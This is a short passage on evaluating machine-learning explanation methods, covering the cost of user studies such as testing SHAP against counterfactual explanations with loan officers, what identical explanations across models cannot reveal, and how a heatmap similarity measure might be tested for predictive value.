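Testing methods on the actual task is often affordable. Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method in one scenario at about 50 dollars. They also warn that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert, and finding 30 radiologists would cost far more than finding 30 people online. But a bank could fairly cheaply test whether its loan officers predict the model's errors better with SHAP or with counterfactual explanations.

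Where such tests are impractical, theory can sometimes show which failures will carry over to users' decisions. If an explanation is identical for two models, no user, however skilled, can tell them apart from the explanation alone or use it to make a decision that depends on the difference. The pairs of models in Blackwell's comparison are useful, even though nobody would build them, because they show what kinds of questions an analyst can't answer with DGSMs or Sobol' indices.

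A successful result is harder to generalise, because it also depends on who the participants are and what they already know. Colin and colleagues' similarity measure could help if it predicts success on new tasks. Researchers could test this by choosing new pairs of classes, predicting from the similarity of the highlighted regions which pairs the heatmaps will help with, and only then recruiting participants.
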